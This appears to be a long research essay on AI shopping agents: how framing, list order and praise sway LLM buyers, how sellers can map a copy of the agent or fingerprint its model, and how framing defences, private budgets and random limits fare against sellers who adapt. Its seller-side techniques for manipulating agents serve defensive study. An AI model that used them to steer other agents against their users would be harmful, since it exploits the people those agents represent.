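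| Model | Median value of an hour | Standard deviation across formats | Deviation as a share of the median | Median for a price-conscious traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | $66.94 | $10.17 | 15% | $49.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | $56.37 | $1.51 | 3% | $31.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $51.12 | $1.49 | 3% | $25.37 |
| Gemma 4 12B | $50.17 | $2.08 | 4% | $26.01 |

The drop from 15 to 2 in the pricing example is therefore about as large as the difference between Muse Glimmer and Qwen, neither of which had a defence. No experiment has shown a defence producing such a drop. For an agent that starts with a deviation of 3, the seller's best price is already about $93 and the buyer keeps less than $7, so a better map can't cost this buyer much more.

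These figures come from models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the value of an hour is only one part of what an agent would pay for a flight. But they suggest that formatting makes some agents hard to predict and has little effect on others.

When formatting affects an agent's choices, tiny differences between the copy's prompt and the live one can make a prediction wrong. Adding four invisible characters after one question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%, making that flight its more likely choice.

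Order can matter more than formatting. GPT-4o would accept a premium of 25.7% for headphones "recommended by audio experts" when they were listed first, but only 13.1% when they were listed second. Buecheler and colleagues report 19.8% for the two orders combined, so a seller who relied on that figure would price too high when listed second and too low when listed first. If the platform orders the two listings at random, the premium has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for the claim of being the best-seller with over 100,000 customers, where the two premiums were 22.8% and 20.4%.

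A defence that removes the framing leaves other sources of uncertainty. The squares of independent deviations add, so a total deviation of 15 could consist of 9 from framing and 12 from everything else. Removing all the framing effect would then raise the price only from $80 to $82, and the buyer's average gain would fall from $17.8 to $16.4. In the earlier example, the gain fell to $4.8 because framing caused nearly all the uncertainty.

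### Which model is shopping

A seller's copy has to run the same model as the live agent. The Shopify catalogue test described by Search Engine Journal gives an idea of how much this matters. Three Claude models each received the same lists of 20 products, 50 times for each of six searches. On average, Sonnet 5 chose its most-picked product 94% of the time, Opus 5 did so 89% of the time and Haiku 4.5 67%. In one fairly typical result, Opus chose the same coffee 48 times out of 50.

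A seller with a copy of Opus could therefore predict about nine picks in ten for these lists by naming the copy's favourite, even though the agent had no defence. A copy of a different model would be much less useful. Across the six searches, two models' favourites matched in only six of 18 comparisons. For water bottles, Haiku chose one brand's bottle 45 times out of 50, while Opus chose another brand's every time.

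All of those picks came from lists in the catalogue's own order. In a separate test, the three models almost stopped choosing the top mineral sunscreen when it moved from first place to last. Over eight skincare searches, Haiku chose the catalogue's top product 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times when it came last. High agreement between repeats can therefore overstate how well an offline map predicts a live agent that receives the list in another order.

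*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) comes much closer to a seller's map, because it estimates how each of 28 models weighs price, quality and brand. Each model chose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Every task was presented in two orders, and prices and other details varied between repetitions. Five models nearly always took the first hotel, so a seller who controlled the order could win their choice without a map by listing its own hotel first.

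The other 23 models had very different preferences, even within one family. At $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one more point on a ten-point review scale, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222 more, and the still smaller Nano $500 more. On the tasks with two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. Some models hardly reacted to price until about $200 and then reacted sharply, so a seller who knew the threshold could price just below it.

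More capable models also chose more consistently, though capability didn't determine what they preferred. So agents may become easier to map as models improve, whether or not builders defend them.

A shop may be able to work out which model is visiting. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing of 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon, using a small script of the kind any website can run. They then trained a classifier to identify the model from these traces. They measured its performance with F1, which combines how often its guesses are right with the share of each model's visits it finds. F1 averaged 74% across the models on one shopping task and 73% on the other, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The highest score for a single model was above 96%.

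The classifier needs a fairly long visit. Its average score across all four tasks was 27% after 10 recorded events and 72% after 100. The score also depends on the browsing software that connects the model to the website. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one program and tested it on another, its score fell to about chance. Training it on traces from both programs brought the score back up to 74% to 81%, so a shop needs examples from each common combination of model and software.

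Hiding the traces is difficult. Random delays and a prompt that prescribed a fixed browsing procedure each confused the original classifier, but retraining it on the altered traces largely restored its accuracy. A program that opens every listing itself and gives the model only a standard form might hide more, since the model would no longer do the browsing. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test such an agent.

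### Which user the agent represents

A seller who knows which model an agent uses still doesn't know the customer's budget or tastes. In Mohammadi's tests, a short description of a price-conscious traveller cut the value that Gemma 4 31B placed on an hour from $51 to $25, while formatting caused a deviation of $1.49. Removing the formatting effect would therefore hardly help a seller predict the agent's choices if the seller can't tell whether the agent has been given such a description.

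The same instruction also made Gemma 4 31B more regular, with a deviation of only 13 cents across formats. A seller who knew the instruction could predict this price almost exactly without any framing defence, so keeping the instruction private matters more here than the format.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred what models would pay for hotel features from their choices between rooms at different prices. They also examined how personas and information about a user's past choices affect the models' behaviour. A seller can easily use the same method, but an outsider's copy of the agent would lack the real user's history.

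A seller can fill some of that gap from the live conversation. Alavi and Nozari had a model estimate from transcripts what buyers would pay, without a catalogue or price list. The seller's agent was told not to bring up budget, though the seller nearly always quoted some prices, which gave the model a clue. A seller may therefore learn something about the user from a transcript that it can't learn from an outsider's copy.

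### Which question the map answers

Even with the right model and user, a price from one kind of question may not predict the answer to another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking six models about a described user's preferences. In one, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they gave two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

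If U(x) is what item x is worth to the user, then for item x at price p and item y at price q the second question should produce

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose a model values one hotel room at $300 and another at $380, and they cost $200 and $250. The second room leaves the user $30 better off than the first, so its price could rise by $30 before the two were equally good. A model that would choose the second room only after a $20 discount has ranked the first room higher.

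The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times per question. For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that one set of item values could explain all the average answers. With the best-fitting values, the average error for each model was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different design, so the larger errors may not be due to hotels themselves.

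The two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in up to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Repeating the questions more times would not remove this disagreement, because the average answers differ. The problem resembles that of incoherent forecasts, which would let a bettor guarantee a profit.

This is a problem for a seller who only asks a copy what it would pay. But the seller can give the copy the live agent's actual task and record whether it buys at each price. Ford and colleagues compared stated amounts, not purchases, and used one wording for each kind of question, so their results don't show that a careful map would fail. Putting offers in a standard form wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because the two questions would still differ even if the descriptions were the same.

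### Which defence the live agent uses

The copy also needs the same defence, because a defence changes what the model reads. Buecheler and colleagues audited Jev, the commercial decision model, with product descriptions as ordinary text. Strong social proof ("Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers") offset a premium of 2.0%. When they passed the same product cards as structured data, it offset 10.8%. A seller who had mapped Jev on ordinary text would have underestimated the sentence's effect on an agent that uses structured input.

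A seller who knows only the model might predict a defended agent worse than an undefended one. The seller regains the advantage if they can query the whole agent, or if many builders use the same published software. To copthe agent exactly, the seller would need the same fields, rounding, sorting rule, set of orders and method of combining answers. If the agent breaks ties with a secret key, the seller can't predict how it will choose between tied offers, but other choices are unaffected.

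### Searching for frames on a copy

A seller can also use a copy to find the most persuasive presentation. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) automated such a search in *Information Design with Large Language Models*. One model writes a slogan and a description of a product line, a second estimates what a particular reader would then believe about the products, and a third scores the text for accuracy. A program calculates how well the seller could do with a reader who holds those beliefs and multiplies this by the accuracy score. The first model receives the result and revises its text.

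In the main example, a fictional outdoor brand wants to attract fashion-conscious customers. Starting from the slogan and description that the clothing company Patagonia uses, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found texts with higher scores. The scores came from the simulated reader, so they don't show that anyone would buy more. (Some of these texts might also convey information about the products, so the paper's idea of framing is broader than a change of presentation that leaves the offers alone.)

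Dütting and colleagues write that when the decision-maker is a language model, querying that model makes the approximation "essentially exact". This is true only if the queried model has the same instructions, user and defence as the live agent. Their method also asks the simulated reader for numerical beliefs instead of a purchase, and Ford and colleagues found that even two numerical judgements from the same model can disagree.

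The paper's theory helps explain how accurate a copy must be. If the seller can change only the framing, it can lose a lot from a tiny error about the buyer's beliefs, because a buyer close to indifference may switch from buying to not buying. If the seller can also adjust the signals that accompany the framing, such as which products carry a discount, its best result changes smoothly with the buyer's beliefs, so small errors do little damage. The seller in the pricing example allows for error by charging about $5 less than the defended agent's average limit.

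There is some evidence that a frame found offline keeps working. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sentences on five pairs of headphones by the premium each offset, chose the best, and measured it again on data they had not used to choose it. It offset 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. The frame transferred successfully, but the test was easy because the task stayed the same and the agent had no private instructions.

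Changes in the surrounding text can undo such a result. In one of Mohammadi's flight questions, putting "only" before the cheaper fare made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose that flight. Mohammadi then added the word to 1,024 versions of the question with slightly different presentation. It made the model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions, less likely in 429 and made no difference in 248. With Gemma 4 31B, the word made the cheaper flight less likely to be chosen in 1,021 versions, so a seller could rely on this counterintuitive effect.

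A partial defence could make a frame more reliable for the seller. If a standard form fixes everything except a free-text field, the seller's sentence still reaches the agent, always surrounded by the same text. A seller who has tested the sentence in that form no longer has to worry that different surrounding text will reverse its effect.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of transfer before and after a framing defence. The closest work is Huang and Xiao's *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), which simulates a car rental market. They measured how language-model renters and assistants behaved on their own, then used the measured rates in a simple rule-based market to forecast what would happen when half the renters received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on. They then ran 30 markets in which language models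 played the renters, assistants and sellers.

| Per renter-day | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted renters' saving on the first day | $13.8 | $13.3 |
| Rise in the daily rental rate | $9.6 | $4.4 |
| Extra spending by renters without assistants | $3.6 | $0.4, indistinguishable from zero |

The offline measurements were a good predictor of the saving on the first day, before sellers had time to respond. The forecast was wrong mainly about how much sellers would then raise their prices. An offline map can therefore predict buyers' choices even when a forecast of the whole market fails. But the assistants had no framing defence to switch on and off, so the study can't show whether such a defence makes the map's predictions better.

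A direct test would need at least three models, such as Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 and a leading commercial model, because framing affects them so differently. Each would run in five versions: undefended, with a standard form, with one answer from a shuffled list, with an average over four orders, and with a vote over five answers to one prompt. Comparing the shuffled version with the averaged one would separate the effect of invariance from that of removing randomness.

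The testers would give each simulated user a written profile and a dollar value for every offer, to calculate what the user gains or loses. They would write 32 presentations of each set of offers, combining eight orders with four wordings that give the same table of facts. The seller could test half of these on copies of the agent. In one condition, live purchases would use presentations drawn at random from the other half. In another, the seller would choose from those it had tested.

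The seller would have a fixed number of queries and record its predictions and prices before any live purchase. The live purchases would use fresh sessions on a later day. For comparison, a seller without a map would charge the single price that had earned the most across all agents.

Prediction accuracy would be the share of live choices that the map gets right. If the live agent picks its favourite option 70% of the time under a given presentation, no map can predict more than 70% of those choices on average. The testers should report this maximum alongside the accuracy, as well as the average error in the predicted reservation price.

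The money lost needs a separate calculation, because a more accurate map isn't always more profitable. Let G be the user's average gain, which is the offer's value minus the price paid, or zero if the agent buys nothing. Two differences matter:

cost of the map = G(seller without a map) − G(seller with a map)

benefit of the defence = G(defended, seller with a map) − G(undefended, seller with a map)

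According to the transfer argument, when frames are random, a defended agent's user would lose more from the map than an undefended agent's user. Even if so, the defence could still be beneficial overall, for instance because the defended agent chooses better offers.

If gains vary by about $10 between purchases, 400 purchases in each condition are enough to detect a $2 difference four times out of five. The live purchases require 57,600 calls to cover both ways of setting the frame and sellers with and without a map. Building maps from 2,000 decisions for each version of each model adds 72,000 calls. At a little over two cents a call, the whole experiment would cost about $2,900. A second round could give the seller an outdated model, a generic user profile or a copy without the defence, to find out which mismatch protects the buyer most.

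## Testing the defended agent against sellers who adapt

A fixed set of test offers can make a defended agent look safer than it will be on the market, because sellers change their prices and listings once they see what the agent buys. Suppose an agent ignores 97% of all rewordings. A seller who tries 100 of them on a copy of the agent, each with an independent 3% chance of working, has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The seller can then use it in every listing, so rewordings that work could make up nearly all the offers the agent sees in the shop, compared with 3% in the builder's test.

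### Two sellers and three ways to state a fee

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, let the sellers' incentives determine the offers. In this simulated market, two sellers of subscriptions compete for one buyer. Over T months, a plan costs

P = s + T × [b + m + r × max(u − f, 0) − d].

Here s is a setup charge, b the base monthly fee, m the seller's markup, u the customer's monthly usage, r the charge for each unit above a free allowance f, and d a monthly credit that applies only if usage reaches a threshold. For example, a 12-month plan might have a setup charge of 6, a base fee of 10, a markup of 4, a charge of 0.50 for each unit above 15, and a credit of 2. A customer who uses 27 units a month and qualifies for the credit pays 6 + 12 × (10 + 4 + 6 − 2) = 222.

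Each seller chooses a markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three descriptions. One description states the rules directly, another reorders the clauses, and the third gives some figures per year or per 100 units, which the buyer has to convert. The price is the same under all three, so they are frames in the strict sense. Each seller has nine choices, so the two sellers have 81 combinations. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 48 pairs of plans, it chose one plan or neither under all 81 combinations, with the plans shown in both orders. It was given each plan's value to the customer.

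Ning compared the unaided model with two assisted versions. In the *calculator* version, the model writes an arithmetic expression for each plan's total, and ordinary code evaluates the expressions and picks the plan with the largest gain. In the *verified totals* version, the model reads the contracts along with the correct totals and chooses a plan itself.

To find out what sellers would do, Ning calculated each seller's average profit in all 81 combinations and looked for a *correlated equilibrium*. Traffic lights are the usual example, because each driver does best to obey the signal as long as the others do. In this market, the signals would come from an imaginary mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each seller its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither seller can expect to earn more by departing from its part while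 the other follows theirs. The mediator doesn't have to exist, since the concept only rules out patterns of behaviour that a seller would want to abandon. Ning reports the equilibrium that is worst for the buyer.

| Buyer | Best choice on fixed offers | Buyer's gain on fixed offers | Buyer's gain in the worst equilibrium | Sellers' profit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, up to 256 tokens of reasoning | 32.99% | −2.39 | −31.00 | 89.75 |
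| Unaided, up to 1,024 tokens | 57.92% | 15.30 | −1.12 | 53.29 |
| Calculator | 84.00% | 31.90 | 32.92 | 49.43 |
| Verified totals | 68.57% | 26.89 | 53.06 | 34.92 |

Gains are in simulation units, and those in the equilibrium column include a small penalty for computing. The buyer with the calculator did better when all 81 combinations counted equally, but the buyer with verified totals gained 20.14 more once sellers could respond. Choosing the worst equilibrium did not cause this reversal, because in each of the four versions the buyer gained the same amount in the best equilibrium as in the worst.

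Because the calculator still made some mistakes, sellers gained from charging high prices and writing confusing descriptions. In one case, the plans cost 166.8 and 288 and were worth 288 and 348 to the customer. The model left out some charges and calculated the costs as 129 and 162, so the code chose the second plan, for a true gain of 60 instead of 121.2. In another 13.82% of cases, the code could not use the model's expressions and bought nothing.

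When a seller faces the calculator and a rival with a markup of 4 and reordered clauses, copying the rival earns the seller an average of 28.23. Dropping the markup reduces that to 20.40, and switching to the direct description reduces it to 17.73. Against a buyer with verified totals and the same rival, a seller using the direct description earns more by dropping the markup (34.20) than by keeping it (31.87).

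Most of the benefit of verified totals came from these lower prices, which sellers had a reason to offer only when buyers had the totals. Ning worked out the sellers' equilibrium behaviour on 32 of the 48 pairs and applied it to the other 16. When sellers behaved as they would towards calculator buyers, the calculator gained 26.51 and the buyer with totals gained 21.03. When sellers behaved as they would towards buyers with totals, prices were lower, and the calculator gained 49.83 and the buyer with totals 52.02.

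When each buyer faced the sellers fitted to it on those 16 held-out pairs, the buyer with verified totals led by 25.51, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. This is good evidence that the advantage carries over to new plans of the same type if sellers keep the strategies they adopted on the old ones. They might not, because on the new plans a seller facing the buyer with the calculator could have gained up to 8.07 by changing strategy, compared with 0.46 for a seller facing the buyer with verified totals.

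Ning therefore also drew 1,000 random resamples of the 48 pairs and solved for a new equilibrium each time. The middle 95% of the differences ran from −13.32 to 33.77, a range that includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of help is better once sellers have fully adjusted. It more firmly supports using some kind of help, because both versions stayed ahead of the unaided model with 1,024 tokens throughout the corresponding 95% ranges.

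The results come from one small model that answered each prompt once. Sellers could not set a markup below zero, and the agent was given totals that were always correct, whereas a real agent would have to obtain them. For a builder, the important finding is that a ranking of agent versions on fixed offers can reverse when sellers respond. Testing for this is affordable, since each version needed 7,776 decisions, which would cost about $175 at the prices used earlier.

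### Why the last few errors still pay

Ning also proves that no complicated description can appear in a correlated equilibrium if the buyer calculates every total exactly, takes the plan with the largest gain, and breaks ties without regard to presentation. Changing a description then doesn't affect the chance of a sale, whatever the rival does. At the same markup, a complicated description therefore brings in the same revenue as the direct one but costs more to write, so it is always less profitable.

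The proof needs only framing invariance, because all it uses is that the description doesn't change the chance of a sale. It would also hold for an agent that makes the same mistake under every description, such as overlooking the setup charge. Sellers would have no reason to complicate their wording for such an agent, but they would have every reason to raise the setup charge. (If complicated wording costs nothing extra, a seller has no reason either to use it or to avoid it.)

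*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) reaches a similar result for a market with three firms. When an agent picks the product with the best true combination of quality and price, the firms' equilibrium prices don't depend on how strongly salience affects human shoppers. The firms still compete on price and quality.

A defence that removes only most of the framing effect is very different. Let x₀ be 1 if the buyer chooses the plan under the direct description and 0 if not, let x₁ be the same for a complicated one, and let c be the cost of providing the plan. Complicating the description changes the seller's profit by

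the average of (P − c) × (x₁ − x₀), minus the cost of writing it.

In Ning's market, reordering the clauses costs the seller 0.05. If the seller makes 50 on each sale, reordering is profitable when it raises the chance of a sale by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose reordering would raise an undefended agent's chance of buying by 20 percentage points, and a defence removes 90% of that increase. The remaining two points earn the seller an average of 1 per customer, which is 20 times the cost. So the seller will still use the complicated description, even though the builder can truthfully report a 90% reduction.

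The average effect can also mislead, because the formula weights each change in sales by the profit on that sale. A description that loses as many customers as it gains still raises the seller's profit if the gains are on the plans with the highest margins. A builder should therefore record the seller's profit for each frame as well as the flip rate, and examine the most profitable frame most closely.

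### Praise pays until the registry removes it

Wang uses a simple model to explain why providers of software tools fill their listings with praise even though they gain nothing from it as a group. In the model, several providers offer equally good tools, and each can pay to add praise. A tool's share of calls is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and adding praise multiplies the tool's weight by k.

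In Wang's data, the multiplier k is about 23 for GPT-5.4-nano. With two providers, one that praises its tool alone gets 23/24 of the calls, or 96%. If both do it, each gets 50%, as before, but now bears the cost of the writing. A provider that then stopped alone would keep only 4%. Praise therefore gains a provider about 46% of all calls whatever the other does, so it is profitable unless it costs more than 92% of what an equal share of the calls is worth. For two providers, this threshold is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives 82% for GPT-5.4-mini, where k is about 10. The multiplier varies a lot with list position, but for any value above one, praise is profitable if it is cheap enough.

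Providers are in a prisoner's dilemma, which the registry can end by stripping out praise and shuffling the list. Each provider can then expect half of the calls whatever it writes, so writing praise is wasted effort, and providers are better off than when they all wrote it. Wang did not test such a registry, and sellers who can no longer use praise have more reason to inflate the figures in their structured fields.

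An agent that removes praise from the offers it reads protects its own customer but hardly changes what sellers write. If such agents make 90% of the calls and agents that behave like nano make the rest, praise still wins a provider 4.6% of all calls, which is more than enough reason to add a few sentences of it.

The platform may not want neutral listings, so a full test of an agent would let the platform adapt too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates six sellers that choose how strongly to manipulate their descriptions, with framing effects at the highest level. Its platform chooses, among other things, how much sellers' payments count in the ranking, which products to endorse and whether to place a decoy.

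### When competition protects an agent with a known weakness

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, compares two mistakes about apples. One person believes that eating an apple will save their life and so values it at $10 million, but still pays the market price because many farms sell apples. Another believes that only one farm's apples will save their life, and the farmer can charge them a fortune if he or she knows this.

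Competition can also protect people whose preferences are inconsistent. In Laibson's example, a consumer has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. On the first day, the consumer gives the two later days equal weight, not foreseeing that on the second day they will care twice as much about that day as about the third. A trader with no rivals first offers 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units in exchange for the original 3, 2 and 1, then on the second day offers 1.84 and 0.92 for what is left. The consumer accepts both trades and ends up with less on every day.

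Economists call a sequence like this a *Dutch book* or money pump. If several traders compete, the first trade gives the consumer 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the second returns them to 3, 2 and 1. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer of this general type in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. By analogy, an agent that prefers X under one frame and Y under another should be hard to exploit this way if other sellers can offer it a better trade at each step.

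The protection has limits. The main result of the earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004), also called *Safety in Markets*, assumes that trading costs nothing. With trading costs, Dutch books become plausible when consumers wrongly predict their own behaviour. Laibson also gives a case in which competitive trade leaves the consumer worse off from every day's point of view without being a Dutch book.

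Other ways of choosing can be exploited even in a market. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies buyers who ask someone who already owns a lottery ticket how it went, and buy one if the answer is good. It shows that these buyers can lose money through ordinary speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. An agent that relies on a few buyers' reviews uses a similar rule.

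An unpredictable agent made the seller cut its price in the single-seller pricing model, but it leads competing sellers to charge more. Suppose two sellers offer identical headphones that cost them $90, and the agent will buy one pair. When the prices differ by $5, it picks the cheaper pair only 73% of the time. Starting from equal prices, a seller who charges one dollar more loses about five percentage points of market share. Because the seller makes half the sales, the extra dollar brings in 50 cents per shopper, while the lost share costs it 5% of its margin. The gain and loss are equal when the margin is $10, so both sellers charge $100. If the agent picks the cheaper pair 73% of the time when the gap is only $1, the margin falls to $2.

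A defence that makes the agent steadier would therefore save this customer $8. Adding sellers is a weak substitute, because in Laibson's figures for bell-shaped noise in buyers' choices, the margin with 1,000 sellers is still 48% of the margin with ten.

Gabaix and Laibson show that sellers can also keep charges hidden in highly competitive markets, even when advertising is free. Laibson describes a printer that sold for $29.99 and would use $2,400 worth of ink over four years. A rival could advertise honest prices, but informed customers may prefer to buy the cheap printer and avoid the expensive extras, and uninformed customers don't notice the difference.

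Sellers may not hand back all their profit from fees through low initial prices. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, explains that if the initial price falls too far, people who don't want the product will take the deal for the money and avoid the fees. This limits how far sellers can cut the price, so they keep some of the profit. A standard form that lists a printer's price but not the cost of its ink would leave an agent exposed to such hidden costs, however consistently it chose.

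### Rival quotes

A rival's offer limits what a seller can charge even when the seller knows the agent's reservation price. Suppose product X is worth $100 to the customer, and a rival sells product Y, worth $90, for $60. Buying Y leaves the customer $30 better off, so the agent should pay at most $70 for X. The agent only has to collect the rival quote before it accepts an offer, and it should ask every seller for a final price without revealing the other sellers' prices.

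This protection depends on the agent valuing the rival correctly. If a sales pitch convinces the agent that Y is worth only $65, Y offers a gain of just $5, and the seller of X can charge $95. Defences against framing therefore also protect against informed pricing when the product has a substitute. Without a substitute, the agent needs to keep its limit private.

### A private limit

Alavi and Nozari had a model infer buyers' limits from transcripts. For some agents, they also replaced the description of the customer with a dollar budget that the agent was to keep secret.

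| What the buyer agent received | Rise in the estimate for each extra dollar of true limit |
|---|---|
| Description of the customer | $1.00 |
| Same description, with identifying details removed from the transcript afterwards | $0.93 |
| Description without any words about money | $0.85 |
| Secret budget, no description | $0.21 |

The second row is the most worrying. Another model had removed the customer's job, lifestyle, possessions and finances from the transcripts, but this made almost no difference because the way the agent shopped still revealed how wealthy the customer was. Agents for the poorest customer hesitated over a $40 price gap, while agents for the richest asked about technical details and didn't object to a $399.99 pair.

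With a secret budget, the estimates averaged $111 when the true budget was $50 and $222 when it was $500. Those estimates are much less useful to a seller, but these agents knew nothing else about the customer. A real agent will often have a description of the customer as well as a budget, and Alavi and Nozari didn't test that combination. They also used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in every role.

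Three remedies have been suggested, but none has been tested. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request, the agent could present a different profile in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that sellers can't link a conversation to a person. The intermediary fits well with a standard form. The agent can ask every seller the same questions for every customer, while a separate program holds the budget and applies the customer's preferences to the answers. The model that talks to the seller then can't reveal the customer's budget or preferences, but the seller also can't tailor its advice to them.

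Accepting or refusing an offer still tells the seller something about the buyer. *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing* (Dong, Miehling and Langbort, 2020) models a customer who learns about a purchase over time while the seller learns about the customer. Its algorithm estimates the best time to stop and buy, and it gave the customer a higher expected payoff than a short-sighted strategy did. In practice, an AI agent should stop asking questions when another answer is unlikely to change the purchase.

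A builder could measure the value of keeping the buyer's limit secret by borrowing the design of *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), which has models bargain under four conditions: both sides know both reservation prices, only the seller knows both, only the buyer knows both, or each side knows only its own. The difference between the buyer's results in the second and fourth conditions is how much the buyer loses when the seller has found out its limit.

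### Random limits

An agent could also vary its limit at random so that sellers can't predict it. This helps only if it leads sellers to charge less. If a seller's price doesn't respond to the agent, randomizing can only do harm. *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (2022) proves that against any given selling strategy, even a random one, some rule of buying below a threshold is a best reply.

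Suppose a product is worth $100 to the customer and costs the only seller $70. The seller knows the agent's rule but not the outcome of a random draw.

| Agent's limit | Seller's best price | Chance of a purchase | Customer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $100 | $100 | 100% | $0 | $30 |
| Random, evenly spread from $60 to $100 | $85 | 37.5% | $5.60 | $5.60 |
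| Always $85 | $85 | 100% | $15 | $15 |

The random limit lowers the price by $15 but loses five purchases in eight. A fixed limit of $85 gets about the same price without losing any. The customer even benefits if the seller studies a copy of the agent, because the seller can then confirm that the agent will walk away at $86.

A fixed low limit makes the agent miss worthwhile purchases when some sellers don't adapt. An agent that never pays more than $90 for a product worth $100 will refuse every seller whose list price is $95. It could instead always accept $90 and accept $95 at random 79% of the time. A seller with a cost of $70 earns $20 at the lower price and an average of $19.75 at the higher one, so it still prefers $90. The agent now refuses sellers with a list price of $95 only 21% of the time. The right percentage depends on the seller's cost, though, and a seller whose cost was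 $85 would charge $95.

The agent should draw its random price limit once per purchase, for instance from a secret key. If it drew a new limit between $60 and $100 for every offer, a seller could keep quoting $98. The agent would have a 5% chance of accepting each quote, and a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20 attempts.

Ning also tested randomness in how long the buyer could reason. The limit was usually 256 tokens, but had a 22.7% chance of being 8,192, and sellers did not know which would apply. On 12 pairs of plans, this buyer's gain in the worst equilibrium was −48.05, compared with −14.28 for a buyer that always had 1,024 tokens and used about as much computing. Sellers respond to average profit, and the buyer's mistakes under the short limit were so profitable that its occasional careful decisions didn't deter sellers. A buyer that always had 8,192 tokens chose correctly 86.93%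 of the time, but its gain was still −4.25. An early pilot with four pairs had favoured random reasoning by about 47 units, so small tests of adapting sellers can be unreliable.

### Limits on querying

A seller needs many offers to find an agent's reservation price, so a builder can try to ration them. If the seller knows only that the price lies between $50 and $250, two offers still leave a range $50 wide. An agent that accepts at most two quotes from each seller per purchase therefore reveals little in the live conversation.

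It is harder to stop a seller from testing copies of the agent, especially if the agent runs on a public model or published software. If the agent runs only as a hosted service, the builder can cap purchases per account and look for accounts that keep visiting the same shop with slightly different budgets. These limits make it harder for a seller to map the agent's behavior, but they don't prevent it, because the seller can open eight accounts and make one test purchase with each. The builder should therefore assume that sellers can learn everything about the agent except the customer's own instructions and any secret key.
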